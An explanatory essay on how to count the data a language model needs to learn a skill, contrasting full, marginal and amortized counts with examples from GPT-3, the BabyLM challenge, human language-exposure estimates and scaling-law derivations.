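# Counting Pretraining or Only New Examples: Two Measures of AI Learning Efficiency

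## What are the two ways of counting the data a model needs?

In machine learning, sample efficiency means how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. If one program plays a card game well after ten hands and another needs ten thousand, the first is more sample-efficient. The term is harder to apply to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because they learn in stages. A developer first trains the model to predict a huge body of text, and later someone wants it to do a particular task. People can either include the data from that first stage when they count what the model needed for the task or leave it out, and those who disagree about how well these models learn are often just counting differently.

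For example, OpenAI trained GPT-3, introduced in 2020, on about 300 billion tokens (a token is the unit of text a language model processes, on average somewhat less than an English word). *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes many tests of the trained model, including one in which it was given the definition of a made-up word and asked to use the word in a sentence. GPT-3 could do this after a single definition.

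How much data GPT-3 needed to learn a new word depends on whether we count its pretraining. If we count only the new example, it needed perhaps thirty tokens, the length of one definition, which is about what a person would need. Including pretraining adds 300 billion tokens, which is far more text than anyone reads in a lifetime.

The 300 billion tokens were used in pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training. In this stage, the model repeatedly guesses the next token while a training procedure adjusts its weights, the numbers inside the model that every copy of it shares. Post-training covers all later training that changes the weights before release. Some of it uses worked examples, and some uses reinforcement learning, where the model makes many attempts at a problem and training strengthens whatever led to the attempts that scored well. The made-up word is an example of in-context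 learning, because the definition was in the model's input and the weights didn't change.

These ways of learning take very different amounts of data for a given task. Training a model further on a single task ("fine-tuning") typically took thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples at the time, according to Brown and colleagues. In-context learning usually took between 10 and 100, because that was all that would fit in GPT-3's input of 2,048 tokens. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with as many as would fit. The last score was the highest that any system, including fine-tuned ones, had yet reached without looking things up.

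### The three measures

P is the number of tokens in the pretraining data, and m is the number of additional tokens the model needs for one new skill, whether in post-training or in the input. K is the number of skills that draw on the same pretraining. The last column assumes that P is 10 trillion, m is 1 million, and K is 10,000.

| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full count | P + m | 10 trillion and 1 million tokens |
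| Marginal count | m | 1 million tokens |
| Amortized cost over K skills | P/K + m | 1.001 billion tokens |

The full count is about ten million times the marginal count. The amortized count equals the full count when there is one skill, and falls towards the marginal count, m, as the number of skills, K, grows. Each skill's share of pretraining falls to m only when K reaches P/m, which here is ten million skills. Below that number, pretraining makes up most of the amortized count, so amortizing over skills improves a model's apparent efficiency much less than one might expect. If each skill needed a billion new tokens, its share of pretraining would already be down to m at K = 10,000.

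The weak point of the formula is K, because nobody has a principled way to count skills. Translating English into French could count as one skill, or as separate skills for menus, contracts and poems. Brown and colleagues plot GPT-3's average score over 42 benchmarks. If those were all its skills, each one's share of pretraining would be about 7 billion tokens, but the number 42 comes from the test suite. The formula also divides P evenly, as if every skill depended equally on every page of the corpus.

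The marginal count, m, means little until one knows what the learner brought to the task. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), a LessWrong essay, argues that most of the apparent human advantage comes from unequal comparisons. It holds that sample efficiency is poorly defined until one specifies the learner's priors, meaning what it already assumes about how the world works. It points out that the same network can look hopeless when it starts from random weights and very quick when it starts from a good pretrained base.

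People also have a P, which is everything they learned before the new task. A teenager who learns to drive in a few dozen hours has already spent well over a decade learning how objects move and what pedestrians tend to do. Comparing the teenager's m with a machine's P + m produces very large ratios, but it is a mistake whichever side one is on, because the line between old and new learning should be the same for both learners.

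### Dividing by uses, and counting other things than data

One can also divide the pretraining data by the number of times the model is used, but the result measures something different. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that models learn very inefficiently, but that this need not be a problem for the companies that build them, because they can use what a model learns across billions of sessions. If a model is pretrained on 10 trillion tokens and used in one billion sessions, pretraining comes to 10,000 tokens a session, roughly the length of a long magazine article.

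That figure helps show whether the training was worth paying for, but not how much data the next skill will take. With ten times as many users, a model has a tenth of the pretraining cost per session but learns no faster. Copying matters a great deal for what a trained model can do in the world, but it does not change m.

The data per use also depends on where the new skill is stored. If training has put the skill into the weights, every copy of the model inherits it, so the data per use is (P + m)/U, where U is the number of uses. If the skill comes from examples in the input, the model has to read them again each time, so the data per use is P/U + m, although someone only has to collect the examples once.

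A method that needs less data can need more computing power. Patel's follow-up essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, gives the example of EfficientZero, a game-playing program that would probably beat a human novice if each had two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game. For every step in the real game, the program plays dozens of simulated games inside its own model of it. It learns faster than the novice per hour of real play, but uses extra computation to do so. The question of what to count in m also arises in post-training. Patel describes models making hundreds to thousands of attempts at each practice problem, so a thousand problems might count as a thousand items of data or, at a thousand attempts each, as a million.

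Some researchers keep the two quantities apart by design. *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts* (2026) compares models that inherit general-language pretraining with models that start from nothing, once with equal numbers of tokens and once with equal computation. The first comparison measures how much the inheritance improves data efficiency, the second how much it improves compute efficiency. The conversion rests on a standard estimate:

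computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model's parameters are roughly its weights. Training the study's reference model, which has 303.4 million parameters, on 3.3 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10^18 arithmetic operations. A model ten times the size trained on the same text would need ten times the computation but no more data.

Money has to be counted separately, because running a model costs something every time. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* points out that a developer cannot amortize these per-use costs as it can the cost of training, though it also notes that the price of any given level of capability falls quickly. Anyone who bases a forecast on "training is expensive" therefore has to specify which expense they mean. Money can buy more computation fairly directly, but whether it can buy more data depends on whether anyone recorded the relevant activity.

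### Where the distinction comes from

Reinforcement learning researchers had names for the two counts before GPT-3. They often train a program on easier "source" tasks before the "target" task they care about, then plot how fast it learns the target. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020), a survey from two months before the GPT-3 paper, notes that this plot starts at time zero even though the program has already spent time on the source tasks. Apart from the units, the marginal count is the survey's "weak transfer" setting, which ignores that earlier time, and the full count is its "strong transfer" setting, which includes it in the learning curve.

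The GPT-3 paper uses both counts in its section on limitations. Brown and colleagues list "poor sample efficiency during pre-training" as a weakness that language models broadly share, and add that GPT-3 is trained on much more text than a person sees in a lifetime. In the same passage, they credit it with a step towards human sample efficiency at test time, when it works from one example or none. The two claims are consistent because the first counts pretraining text and the second counts only the examples given at test time.

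The paper is also a source for the idea of amortizing, though it applies the idea to computation and electricity. In a discussion of energy use, Brown and colleagues write that one should consider how training resources "are amortized over the lifetime of a model". They note that GPT-3 can generate 100 pages of text for about 0.4 kilowatt-hours, a few cents' worth of power. Their sentence on amortizing mentions both the variety of purposes a model will serve and the specific tasks for which people will fine-tune it, so it already mixes uses with skills. Dividing the training text among skills is a later extension, and the paper cannot be cited as support for it.

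The clearest early argument over the two counts took place on LessWrong, an online forum whose members have long discussed AI risk. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, had noticed a tension between two common beliefs, that deep learning needs enormous amounts of data and that larger networks need fewer exposures to each item. In *Is GPT-3 already sample efficient*, he asked how often a fact must appear in the training text before GPT-3 can recall it. For example, he asked whether the names of fairly obscure people whom the model could identify had each appeared ten times or ten thousand times.

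One reply proposed to resolve the puzzle by separating total from marginal efficiency. GPT-3 is very inefficient in total, since it had to read more than a thousand times as much text as a person can, but on the margin it picks up a new text-based task about as easily as a person does. The reply compared GPT-3 to an engine that took a lot of effort to build and can now take on more jobs with little extra effort.

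Kokotajlo found the distinction helpful but objected to how it counted human data. Someone who reads ten hours a week for twenty years gets through about 300 million tokens, while GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion. But that person has also spent those years watching and listening, and if all of this counts as training data, people are no longer obviously the more efficient learners. A good reply was that anyone who counts a person's sights and sounds must also count what the person learned from them, such as walking and handling things, which GPT-3 can't do. Kokotajlo answered that nobody had trained a network the size of a brain on the quantity and variety of data a person gets, so GPT-3's performance could not show how well such a network would do. Kokotajlo also warned against relying heavily on this reasoning.

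The objection makes the full count for people less certain, because that count depends on how one measures a childhood, but it doesn't affect the marginal count. Another answer in *Is GPT-3 already sample efficient* addressed the same difficulty. It argued that a person who learns Pac-Man in ten games already has skills that nobody can list, so a fair comparison would first give the machine those same skills.

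### The argument that depends on the count

The choice of count matters beyond bookkeeping because of an argument that powerful AI, and with it the danger from powerful AI, is a long way off. Put plainly, it runs:

1. A system with dangerous general competence would need a very large number of different skills.
2. Current models need a vast body of data for each skill.
3. For most skills no such body of data exists, and producing one takes years of activity in the real world.
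4. So dangerous general competence is far off, however fast models improve where data is plentiful.

Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, defends most of this. Bouchard argues that general intelligence is, or at least requires, the ability to learn quickly from little data, so a large stock of slowly learned skills would not qualify. The essay uses psychotherapy as an example of missing data. Privacy keeps nearly all sessions from being recorded, which already makes the work hard to teach to students, and a learner that needs a thousand times more examples than a student could not get them. Bouchard puts the chance of artificial general intelligence before the end of 2032 at well under one in a thousand.

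Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that even if AI systems take over AI research, a data centre full of them will not work out how to cure Alzheimer's or build mosquito-sized killer drones, because getting good at most things takes practice and the material for practice does not exist yet. Reed notes that there is no public archive of won knife fights or negotiations with the Houthis, as there is of computer code, and writes that this "may save us all."

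Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who used to lead AI research at Meta, contrasts systems that can pass the bar exam with the 17-year-old who learns to drive in 20 hours, and concludes that the field is "missing something big" (*LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). He also calls fears of human extinction destructive and wrong (*AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, Axios, 2026).

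Step 2 is a claim about m, but much of the evidence given for it concerns P. Bouchard's main example is AlphaStar, a program that needed thousands of years of simulated play to master the video game StarCraft II. AlphaStar had no broad pretraining to draw on, so its training shows how much data a learner needs for a skill when it starts with almost nothing. The famous ratios of how much a model reads to how much a person reads have the same limitation, because the developer pretrains the model once and doesn't have to repeat that for the next skill. These ratios would support step 2 only if m were also large.

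Patel recognizes this and argues directly that m is large. *The data black hole at the center of AI* says that even after pretraining, each skill takes at least hundreds of human experts writing examples and marking schemes, whereas an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to pick up another programming language. Reed's version doesn't need a ratio, because even a very efficient learner has nothing to learn from when there is no relevant data.

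Steps 1 to 3 could be true of today's models without being very reassuring. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* recounts that Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, agrees with Bouchard that current methods lack something fundamental. But Byrnes infers that much better algorithms have yet to be found, and guesses that a human-level system could then train on a single gaming graphics card. On that view, the inefficiency of current models is a reason for alarm.

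The word "general" also limits the conclusion. Reed makes an exception for programming, where the public record consists of the work itself rather than people's descriptions of it. Breaking into computers mostly involves reading and writing code, so a model could become dangerous at that well before it was competent at most other things, without contradicting the sceptical argument.

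## How far behind people are models when everything is counted?

If pretraining isn't counted, a developer can make almost any learner look quick by preparing it for long enough. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, built a definition of intelligence around this problem. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that a system's skill at a task reveals little about its intelligence, because experimenters can give it as much skill as they want through unlimited training data or built-in knowledge.

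Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills across a range of tasks (its "scope"), given its priors, its experience, and how much the tasks differ from anything it has met before. Nobody is born knowing chess, for example, so a person who plays well must have learned it with abilities that would be useful for many other things. We can't infer the same about a chess program, whose strength may come from its programmers' knowledge or from millions of practice games. Chollet grants that measuring skill alone is right when we only want the machine to do that task.

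This is close to the full count, P + m, except that the full count gives a model no credit for breadth. On Chollet's definition, a system that turned its reading into a thousand skills would rate above one that turned the same reading into ten. Chollet also wanted people and machines to start from the same point, so he designed ARC, the predecessor of today's ARC-AGI-3, as a set of visual puzzles built around knowledge as close as possible to what people are born with.

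*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, accepts that quick learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all we ordinarily mean by the word. That seems fair, because a surgeon who needed twice as many years of training as her colleagues can still operate.

Linzen (2020), in *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?*, criticized how researchers ranked language models. SuperGLUE, a leading test at the time, averaged models' scores on several language-understanding tasks, regardless of how much text they had been pretrained on. In the year to October 2019, the pretraining corpora of well-known models grew from 3.3 billion words, for Google's BERT, to about 130 billion, for its successor T5. Although the two models differed mainly in scale, T5 scored 88.9% on SuperGLUE, more than 20 points above BERT and just below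 untrained human annotators, who scored 89.8%.

On such a ranking, a model that learns well from a few dozen million words ranks below one trained on thousands of times as much text. Linzen worried that researchers would spend years on designs that only work with more text than any person will ever encounter. He proposed training every model on the same moderately sized corpus, with separate rankings for smaller and smaller portions of it, some below 100 million words. He also wanted the models to learn each test task with very little instruction, so a good score would have required both a small P and a small m.

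### How much language does a person get?

Nobody has recorded a whole childhood, so every estimate extrapolates from a short sample. Linzen cites recordings of an MIT professor's child, who heard or spoke roughly eight million words between the ages of 9 and 24 months. At that rate, a child would reach about 80 million words by age 13. Children in poorer Western families hear around three million words a year, or about 40 million by the same age. Tsimane parents in Bolivia talk to their children for about a fifteenth as many minutes per hour as highly educated American parents do.

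Frank (2023) extended the estimates to age 20 in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*. Someone who grows up hearing little language and doesn't read gets about 30 million words, while someone who grows up hearing a lot of it and reads two or three books a week could reach 400 million. The difference is thirteenfold, but Frank points out that even a child who hears much less language can learn the rules of a new board game at school.

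People are usually said to encounter about 100 million words by age 12 or 13, but estimates based on the same 2017 study of young children's language range from tens of millions to a billion. *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (Renduchintala and Bhatia, 2026) cites the study and gives 100 million for a 13-year-old. *Once Upon a Time* (Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from it to between 100 million and a billion. The LessWrong essay that attributes most of the human advantage to unequal comparisons uses it to estimate tens of millions by age 12.

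In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person takes in 200 million tokens by adulthood. He assumes that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour, which gives roughly that total over 18 years of 16-hour days. He estimates that frontier models, the most capable of their time, are trained on between tens and hundreds of trillions of tokens. The table shows ratios between several of these figures. It counts a word as one token, which overstates the ratio by perhaps a third where the units differ.

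| Model's reading | Person's language | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| T5 in 2019: 130 billion words | Before adulthood, Linzen's upper figure: 100 million words | 1,300 |
| Frontier model, low: 10 trillion tokens | Age 13, highest estimate from Mayer Martins and colleagues: 1 billion words | 10,000 |
| Frontier model, low: 10 trillion tokens | Adulthood, Patel: 200 million tokens | 50,000 |
| Frontier model, high: 100 trillion tokens | Adulthood, Patel: 200 million tokens | 500,000 |
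| Frontier model, high: 100 trillion tokens | Age 13, round figure: 100 million words | 1 million |
| Frontier model, high: 100 trillion tokens | Age 20, Frank's lower figure: 30 million words | 3.3 million |

Most of the spread in the ratio comes from the models. The amount of training text grows by a factor of nearly 800 from T5 to the high frontier figure, while the human estimates in the table differ by a factor of about 33. So the ratio goes up whenever a developer trains on more text, even if the model learns just as much from each page.

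Both sides of the current dispute are a little imprecise about the ratio. Patel calls the gap "close to a million fold", but that figure requires about 200 trillion tokens of training data. The LessWrong author says a 12-year-old's 100 million words are roughly four orders of magnitude fewer than the tens of trillions of tokens in a frontier corpus, but the difference is at least five orders of magnitude.

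A bigger problem is that none of these ratios compares a model and a person of equal skill. A model that has read 100 trillion tokens has far more knowledge, across far more subjects, than any one person. To measure the gap properly, we would need to know how little a model could read and still do what a person does. T5 gives a rough indication, since it nearly matched the annotators after reading 1,300 times as much as Linzen's young adult. But this comparison favors T5, because models in these tests can train on up to hundreds of thousands of examples from the same source as the test questions, while the annotators relied on their general understanding of language.

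### Training models on a child's share of text

The BabyLM challenge, which Linzen helps organize, has put much of his proposal into practice since 2023. Entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words in the "strict" track, or 10 million in "strict-small", and can choose the words themselves. They submit the model's results on a shared set of tests from the organizers.

The best-known of these is BLiMP, a grammar test with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each pair contains a grammatical sentence and an almost identical ungrammatical one. A model gets the pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that the best BabyLM model, GPT-BERT, scores 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million.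 Individual people score close to 90%, and their pooled answers reach 96%.

Bazin and colleagues conclude that models trained on 100 million words or fewer don't consistently reach human level on any syntax test they reviewed. The models fall much further short on the constructions that linguists argue about most, which children rarely hear. A small GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words got 65% on a test of these constructions, and even with 50 million words, such models do barely better than chance at forming questions. Children process syntax much as adults do by age five, after hearing about 50 million words.

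Models trained on vastly more text do no better on BLiMP, so the shortfall is hard to put down to too little text. Renduchintala and Bhatia give a score of 84.2% for the largest Llama 3 model, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on over 15 trillion tokens, about 150,000 times as much text as GPT-BERT was allowed. I wouldn't read anything into a two-point difference between separate evaluations, but *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) also reports that some entries were comparable to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on this test.

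Renduchintala and Bhatia suspected that ordinary web text contains too few examples of certain constructions. They trained a small GPT-2 model on 100 million tokens and found nine constructions on which it scored below chance. For each one, they retrained the model from scratch with 1% of the text replaced by passages that used that construction, and accuracy improved for eight of the nine. On one, which concerns words like "himself", accuracy rose from 37.2% to 78.9%, compared with 49.6% for the large Llama model. About 30 example sentences in the whole corpus were enough to reach 72.3%. For this part of grammar, the choice of text mattered much more than the amount.

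Knowledge of the world is harder to learn from so little text. EWoK tests basic knowledge of physical and social situations, also by comparing pairs. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports the highest strict-track EWoK score as of September 2026, 59.5%, which is less than ten points above guessing. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, every entry in the 2025 round scored below people.

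Charpentier and colleagues wanted to replace some of their fine-tuning tests with prompts, which would have taken less compute, but found that models trained on so little data don't reliably learn from examples in a prompt. They kept the fine-tuning, with up to 10,000 training examples per task. A model with a child-sized P therefore still needs a large m, whereas a child learns with a small amount of both.

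The same report cites earlier work that found that the internal mechanism needed for in-context learning forms only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, about 12 to 25 times Patel's figure for a whole upbringing. This ratio is a minimum, because the mechanism is necessary for learning from examples as a person does but may be far from sufficient. Still, it is far below a million, and I think it shows how much of the headline ratios comes from everything else that large models learn.

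In 2025, no entry in the challenge's 100-million-word track beat the organizers' best baselines, which used the design that had won the year before. The best entry scored 58.4 on the language tasks, compared with 63.0 for the best baseline. Wilcox (2025) is more favourable about the first round, concluding that models can learn robust generalizations about language from a human-sized dataset, though not yet in ways that resemble human learning.

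### What BabyLM leaves out of the count

The limit of 100 million words applies to distinct text, and most models train on that text several times. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) caps total exposure at one billion words, or about ten passes. The first two rounds had no cap because the organizers reasoned that people can revisit their memories. Bazin and colleagues object that the organizers never justified this idea, and that a child hears each sentence once.

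The challenge also lets larger models help without counting the words they were trained on. Mayer Martins and colleagues used this rule in 2025. They had a small model write 331,200 short stories, had a Llama model mark them for readability, coherence and creativity, and trained the small model to earn higher marks. A model trained on 90 million words before this exercise outperformed one trained on 500 million words without marking. The exercise added only a million words of input, so the marking replaced about 410 million words of training text.

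This is a large saving, but the same Llama model gave the marks and judged the result, and it had first needed its own huge pretraining. Renduchintala and Bhatia's added sentences came from a model with 120 billion parameters, and a third of the winning GPT-BERT's training text in 2024 came from Cosmopedia, a collection written by another large model. Under the 2026 rules, an entrant who copies a teacher model's output probabilities has to count the teacher's training words, but one who uses only its text or marks doesn't. A strict full count would include the teacher model's training words in every case. It would then be odd to leave out what a child's parents and teachers had read, which nobody proposes to count.

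### Do people have a bill of their own?

A common objection to the ratios is that evolution has already pretrained people. Patel answers that the genome is too small. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, with only 1 to 2% coding for proteins, while a frontier model's parameters take up terabytes. His figure is too high, since three billion base pairs at two bits each come to 750 megabytes. A newborn therefore can't have inherited anything like a set of trained weights. Patel thinks evolution instead found good settings for the learning process and good loss functions, which measure the error that learning tries to reduce. The LessWrong author also accepts the storage limit, and adds inborn drives such as hunger, pain and curiosity to the list of what evolution supplied.

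I think this answer rules out a large inherited store of facts, but it doesn't show that evolution only slightly reduced the amount of data we need. A short rule about how to learn can replace an enormous number of examples. Frank lists inborn "core knowledge" of objects, agents and events as one candidate explanation for the gap, and the size of the genome doesn't rule that out.

Nobody knows how to convert evolution into tokens, and counting it as part of human learning would raise the question of whether to count what models inherit too. A new model starts with network designs and training methods that took decades of research to find, and people with evolved brains wrote the text it reads. Leaving this kind of inheritance out of both counts is simpler, but the resulting ratio compares two learners with different starting points.

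*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) tested how much prior knowledge helps people by keeping them from using it. The researchers built a simple platform game in which the player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an angry pink monster. The only instruction was to use the arrow keys. The researchers then changed the graphics but not the underlying game, and had a different group of 120 people play each version.

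| Version of the game | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Original graphics | 1.8 minutes |
| Objects shown as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 minutes |
| Decoy blocks added, so that nothing stands out | 7.7 minutes |
| Platforms and ladders that all look different | 7.6 minutes |
| All of these visual cues hidden | about 20 minutes |

In the last version, players died about 40 times on average, compared with three in the original, and moved almost at random. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. The 20-minute figure covers only the people who finished within the 30-minute limit, so it probably understates the difficulty.

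Familiar cues therefore made people about eleven times faster. The main game was too hard for the learning programs of the time, so Dubey and colleagues used a smaller one to see how much of the gap between people and machines these cues explain. People finished it in about 3,000 actions with normal graphics and 6,500 with disguised ones. A reinforcement learning program needed about 4 million either way, so the disguise cut the human advantage from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold. If hiding every cue slowed people elevenfold here too, which nobody tested, the advantage would still be around 120-fold.

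People in the disguised game still knew a lot, including that things fall, that the left arrow moves you left and that games have goals. With normal graphics, rotating the game's gravity or reversing the controls raised the time to about three minutes. The experiment is good evidence that prior knowledge accounts for a large part of the human advantage in games. It is weak evidence of how much of that advantage remains today, because the program was from 2018 and later ones such as EfficientZero learn much faster.

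The program also had a prior. Hiding the meaning of objects didn't affect its performance, but it needed nearly twice as many actions when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to its convolutional network, which treats a visual pattern the same way wherever it appears on the screen. This design takes very little information to specify, so I wouldn't judge evolution's contribution by the number of bytes in the genome.

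Dubey and colleagues also compared their results with studies of infants. The cue that mattered most to players was that distinct objects are worth investigating, which matches a notion of objects that babies have by two months. Babies start to group things by similarity at three to five months and to recognize particular objects quickly at 18 to 24 months. They have plenty of time to learn these later abilities, and nearly all the data they have to learn from comes through the senses.

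### Counting what people see and hear

If sensory data belongs in the human count, the gap could shrink greatly or even reverse. Patel estimates that a person takes in the equivalent of tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, which would still be far less than a frontier model receives. The LessWrong author estimates that a child receives about 300 terabytes through the optic nerves by age 12, assuming about a million fibres per eye, each carrying roughly 10 bits a second, and allowing for overlap between the two eyes. A text corpus of 40 trillion tokens takes up about 80 terabytes, but its information content is only about 20 terabytes. Measured by information content, the child has received about 15 times as much data as the model.

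The two estimates are much further apart than they look. At the LessWrong essay's rate of four bits per token, 300 terabytes is about 600 trillion tokens, roughly a thousand times the upper part of Patel's range. Neither conversion measures how much a child could learn from the data. Someone who looks at the same wall for an hour receives many bits but learns very little, and the essay corrects for such repetition only to the extent that the retina removes it. Many current models also train on images and video, which would have to count toward the models' total.

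Blind and deaf people are the best evidence against giving sensory data much weight. Patel argues that they have the same general intelligence as everyone else, and that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million language tokens. Steven Byrnes, in a comment on the LessWrong essay, makes a similar point about deafblind people and people born blind. He thinks vision supplies more than 99% of the brain's sensory data, though he says he hasn't rechecked the figure. If he is right, someone born blind gets less than 1% as much sensory data as a sighted person.

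Neither of them cites a study, but the basic observation about blindness is hard to dispute, and it is a strong argument against explaining human learning by the volume of visual data. Experience outside language could still be important. Unlike a text-only model, a deafblind child can touch and move things and find out what happens, and that may teach more per bit than watching does.

Linzen argued that researchers should test the sensory argument by building models that learn from sights as well as words and seeing whether they need less text. BabyLM has tried this with captioned pictures, which are a poor substitute for a child's sensory experience. According to Choshen and colleagues, no entry in the image-and-text track beat the organizers' baselines, and the organizers dropped the separate track in 2026, partly because so few people entered. Charpentier and colleagues suggest that the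 organizers' ready-made image data may have held entrants back.

### Would a larger model close the gap?

Larger models learn more from the same amount of text, and the brain is larger than any current model. Patel compares its roughly 100 trillion synapses with about 5 trillion parameters in a frontier model. The LessWrong author uses somewhat different figures and gets a factor of about 15 instead of 20, and sees size as one reason why people learn from so little. Patel thinks size can't explain much of the gap, and the argument rests on a formula from DeepMind's 2022 study of its Chinchilla model:

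L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model could remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The constants A, B, a and b are fitted to experiments. The second term is how much having too small a model adds to the loss, and the third is how much having too little data adds.

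Suppose a developer has split a fixed computing budget between parameters and data in the best possible way. We can then work out how much less data an unlimited number of parameters would require:

1. Computation is proportional to N × D, so using 1% more data means using about 1% fewer parameters. At the best split, such a small shift gains as much as it loses, which means that a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b.
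2. The penalty for model size is therefore b/a times the penalty for data, and the two add up to (1 + b/a) × B/D^b.
3. With unlimited parameters, the size penalty disappears. The model can then reach the same loss with a smaller amount of data, D′, for which B/D′^b = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b.
4. Rearranging gives D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b).

With the Chinchilla values, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, the answer is about 8.5, which Patel rounds to 10. It doesn't depend much on the exact constants. If both exponents were 0.35, it would be about 7. A model 20 times larger, roughly Patel's estimate for the brain, would need about 4.5 times less data. If people really are thousands of times more efficient, current models won't catch up with them just by getting bigger.

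The starting point matters more than the constants. Developers often train a model on far more text than the best split between model size and data would call for, because a smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards. A model trained on ten times the recommended data for its size has a relatively large size penalty, so unlimited parameters would cut the data needed by a factor of about 29. The developer could also reuse text. The LessWrong author notes that training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on an equal amount of new text. Together, these might cut the amount of distinct text by a factor of a hundred or so if the savings multiply, which is a big assumption.

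The derivation also assumes that the formula still holds for models far larger than any in the original experiments, and that the type of text, network design and training method stay the same as size changes. A better design could change the curve's constants or its form. So Patel's conclusion that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether" is compatible with the LessWrong author's view that known ideas, such as letting a model plan and practise inside its own simulation of the world, will close much of the remaining gap. They disagree mainly about how much is left to explain once the comparison is fair.

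I think Patel is right that size alone won't close the gap, but the formula doesn't show how far behind people models are. It measures skill by loss, and according to the LessWrong essay, people are worse at predicting the next token than language models were in 2022. A person who has taken in 200 million tokens has learned to do other things, such as following an argument or running a household, but hasn't reached a frontier model's loss. No scaling formula gives the amount of text a model would need to learn those things.

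BabyLM is closer to a direct test because it fixes the amount of language and measures what the model can do. But the strict-track GPT-BERT baselines have about 120 million parameters, around a millionth of Patel's estimate of the number of synapses in the brain. Their results show what very small networks learn from a child-sized amount of text, and a network the size of a brain might do considerably better with the same text.

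## Why should pretraining make later learning cheap?

Someone who can already recognize the letter A has a head start in learning to recognize B. Both tasks involve ignoring small shifts and rotations of the image, and a learner that can do this for one letter can reuse the ability for other characters. Machine learning researchers call a reusable way of describing the input a representation. If pretraining produces a good one, the learner needs only enough data to learn what is specific to a new skill, so the marginal count, m, could be small even though P is enormous.

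### How sharing lowers the cost per task

Jonathan Baxter (2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, worked out how much data this could save. The model is a neural network in two parts. A large shared part, with W adjustable weights, turns the input into k features, and a small separate part for each task combines those features into an answer. If the network learns n tasks together, the number of examples it needs of each task grows no faster than roughly

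k + W/n

Only a task's own examples carry information about the weights that belong to that task, of which there are about k. Examples from all n tasks carry information about the W shared weights, so each task has to supply only a share, W/n, of the data for those. Suppose that W is 1,000,000 and k is 100:

| Tasks learned together (n) | Examples per task (k + W/n) | Examples in total |
|---|---|---|
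| 1 | 1,000,100 | 1,000,100 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 2 million |
| 1,000,000 | 101 | 101 million |

Learning 10,000 tasks together takes about twice as much data as learning one. These figures leave out constants and the terms for accuracy and confidence, so only their ratios are meaningful. The full bound includes a factor of 1/ε², where ε is the largest gap we will accept between error on the training data and error on new data. If ε is 0.1, that factor is 100.

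The formula has the same form as the amortized data per skill over K skills, P/K + m, but here the divided term is the data needed to learn something the tasks actually share. Baxter also proved a lower bound of almost the same form for networks whose units give only yes-or-no outputs. With much less data than that bound, any learning method will fail on some set of n tasks.

Once the network has learned the features, a new task needs only about k examples, or 100 in this case. But Baxter's guarantee that the features will suit tasks outside the training set requires about W training tasks, or a million here, so 10,000 would be far too few for the guarantee to apply. The requirement may be much too strict. In an experiment that Baxter cites, features learned from 400 Japanese characters were good enough to classify some 2,600 others, although the network had several hundred thousand weights.

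The guarantee also has two limits that matter more than the constants. First, it covers only average performance. If the average error on new tasks is 1%, as many as one task in ten could still have an error of 10% or more. Second, the new task must come from the same "environment", Baxter's term for the source from which the training tasks are randomly drawn. A network trained to recognize thousands of faces should be able to learn another face from few examples, but the guarantee doesn't extend to predicting stock prices.

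### When the training tasks don't cover the new one

Later results put the cost of the representation and the cost of the new task in separate terms. Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, consider a learner that trains on T tasks with n₁ examples each and then gets n₂ examples of a new one. In the simplest version, each input is a list of d numbers, which the shared representation compresses to k numbers. The error on the new task is then at most about

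dk/(n₁T) + k/n₂

A learner without the representation has an error of about d/n₂. Suppose d is 10,000 and k is 10, again ignoring constants. To bring each term down to 0.1, the prepared learner needs 100 examples of the new task, while the unprepared one needs 100,000. Preparation takes a million examples across all the training tasks, ten times as many as learning one task from scratch. On the full count, preparation therefore starts to save examples after about ten new tasks, while on the marginal count the prepared learner is a thousand times as efficient from the first new task.

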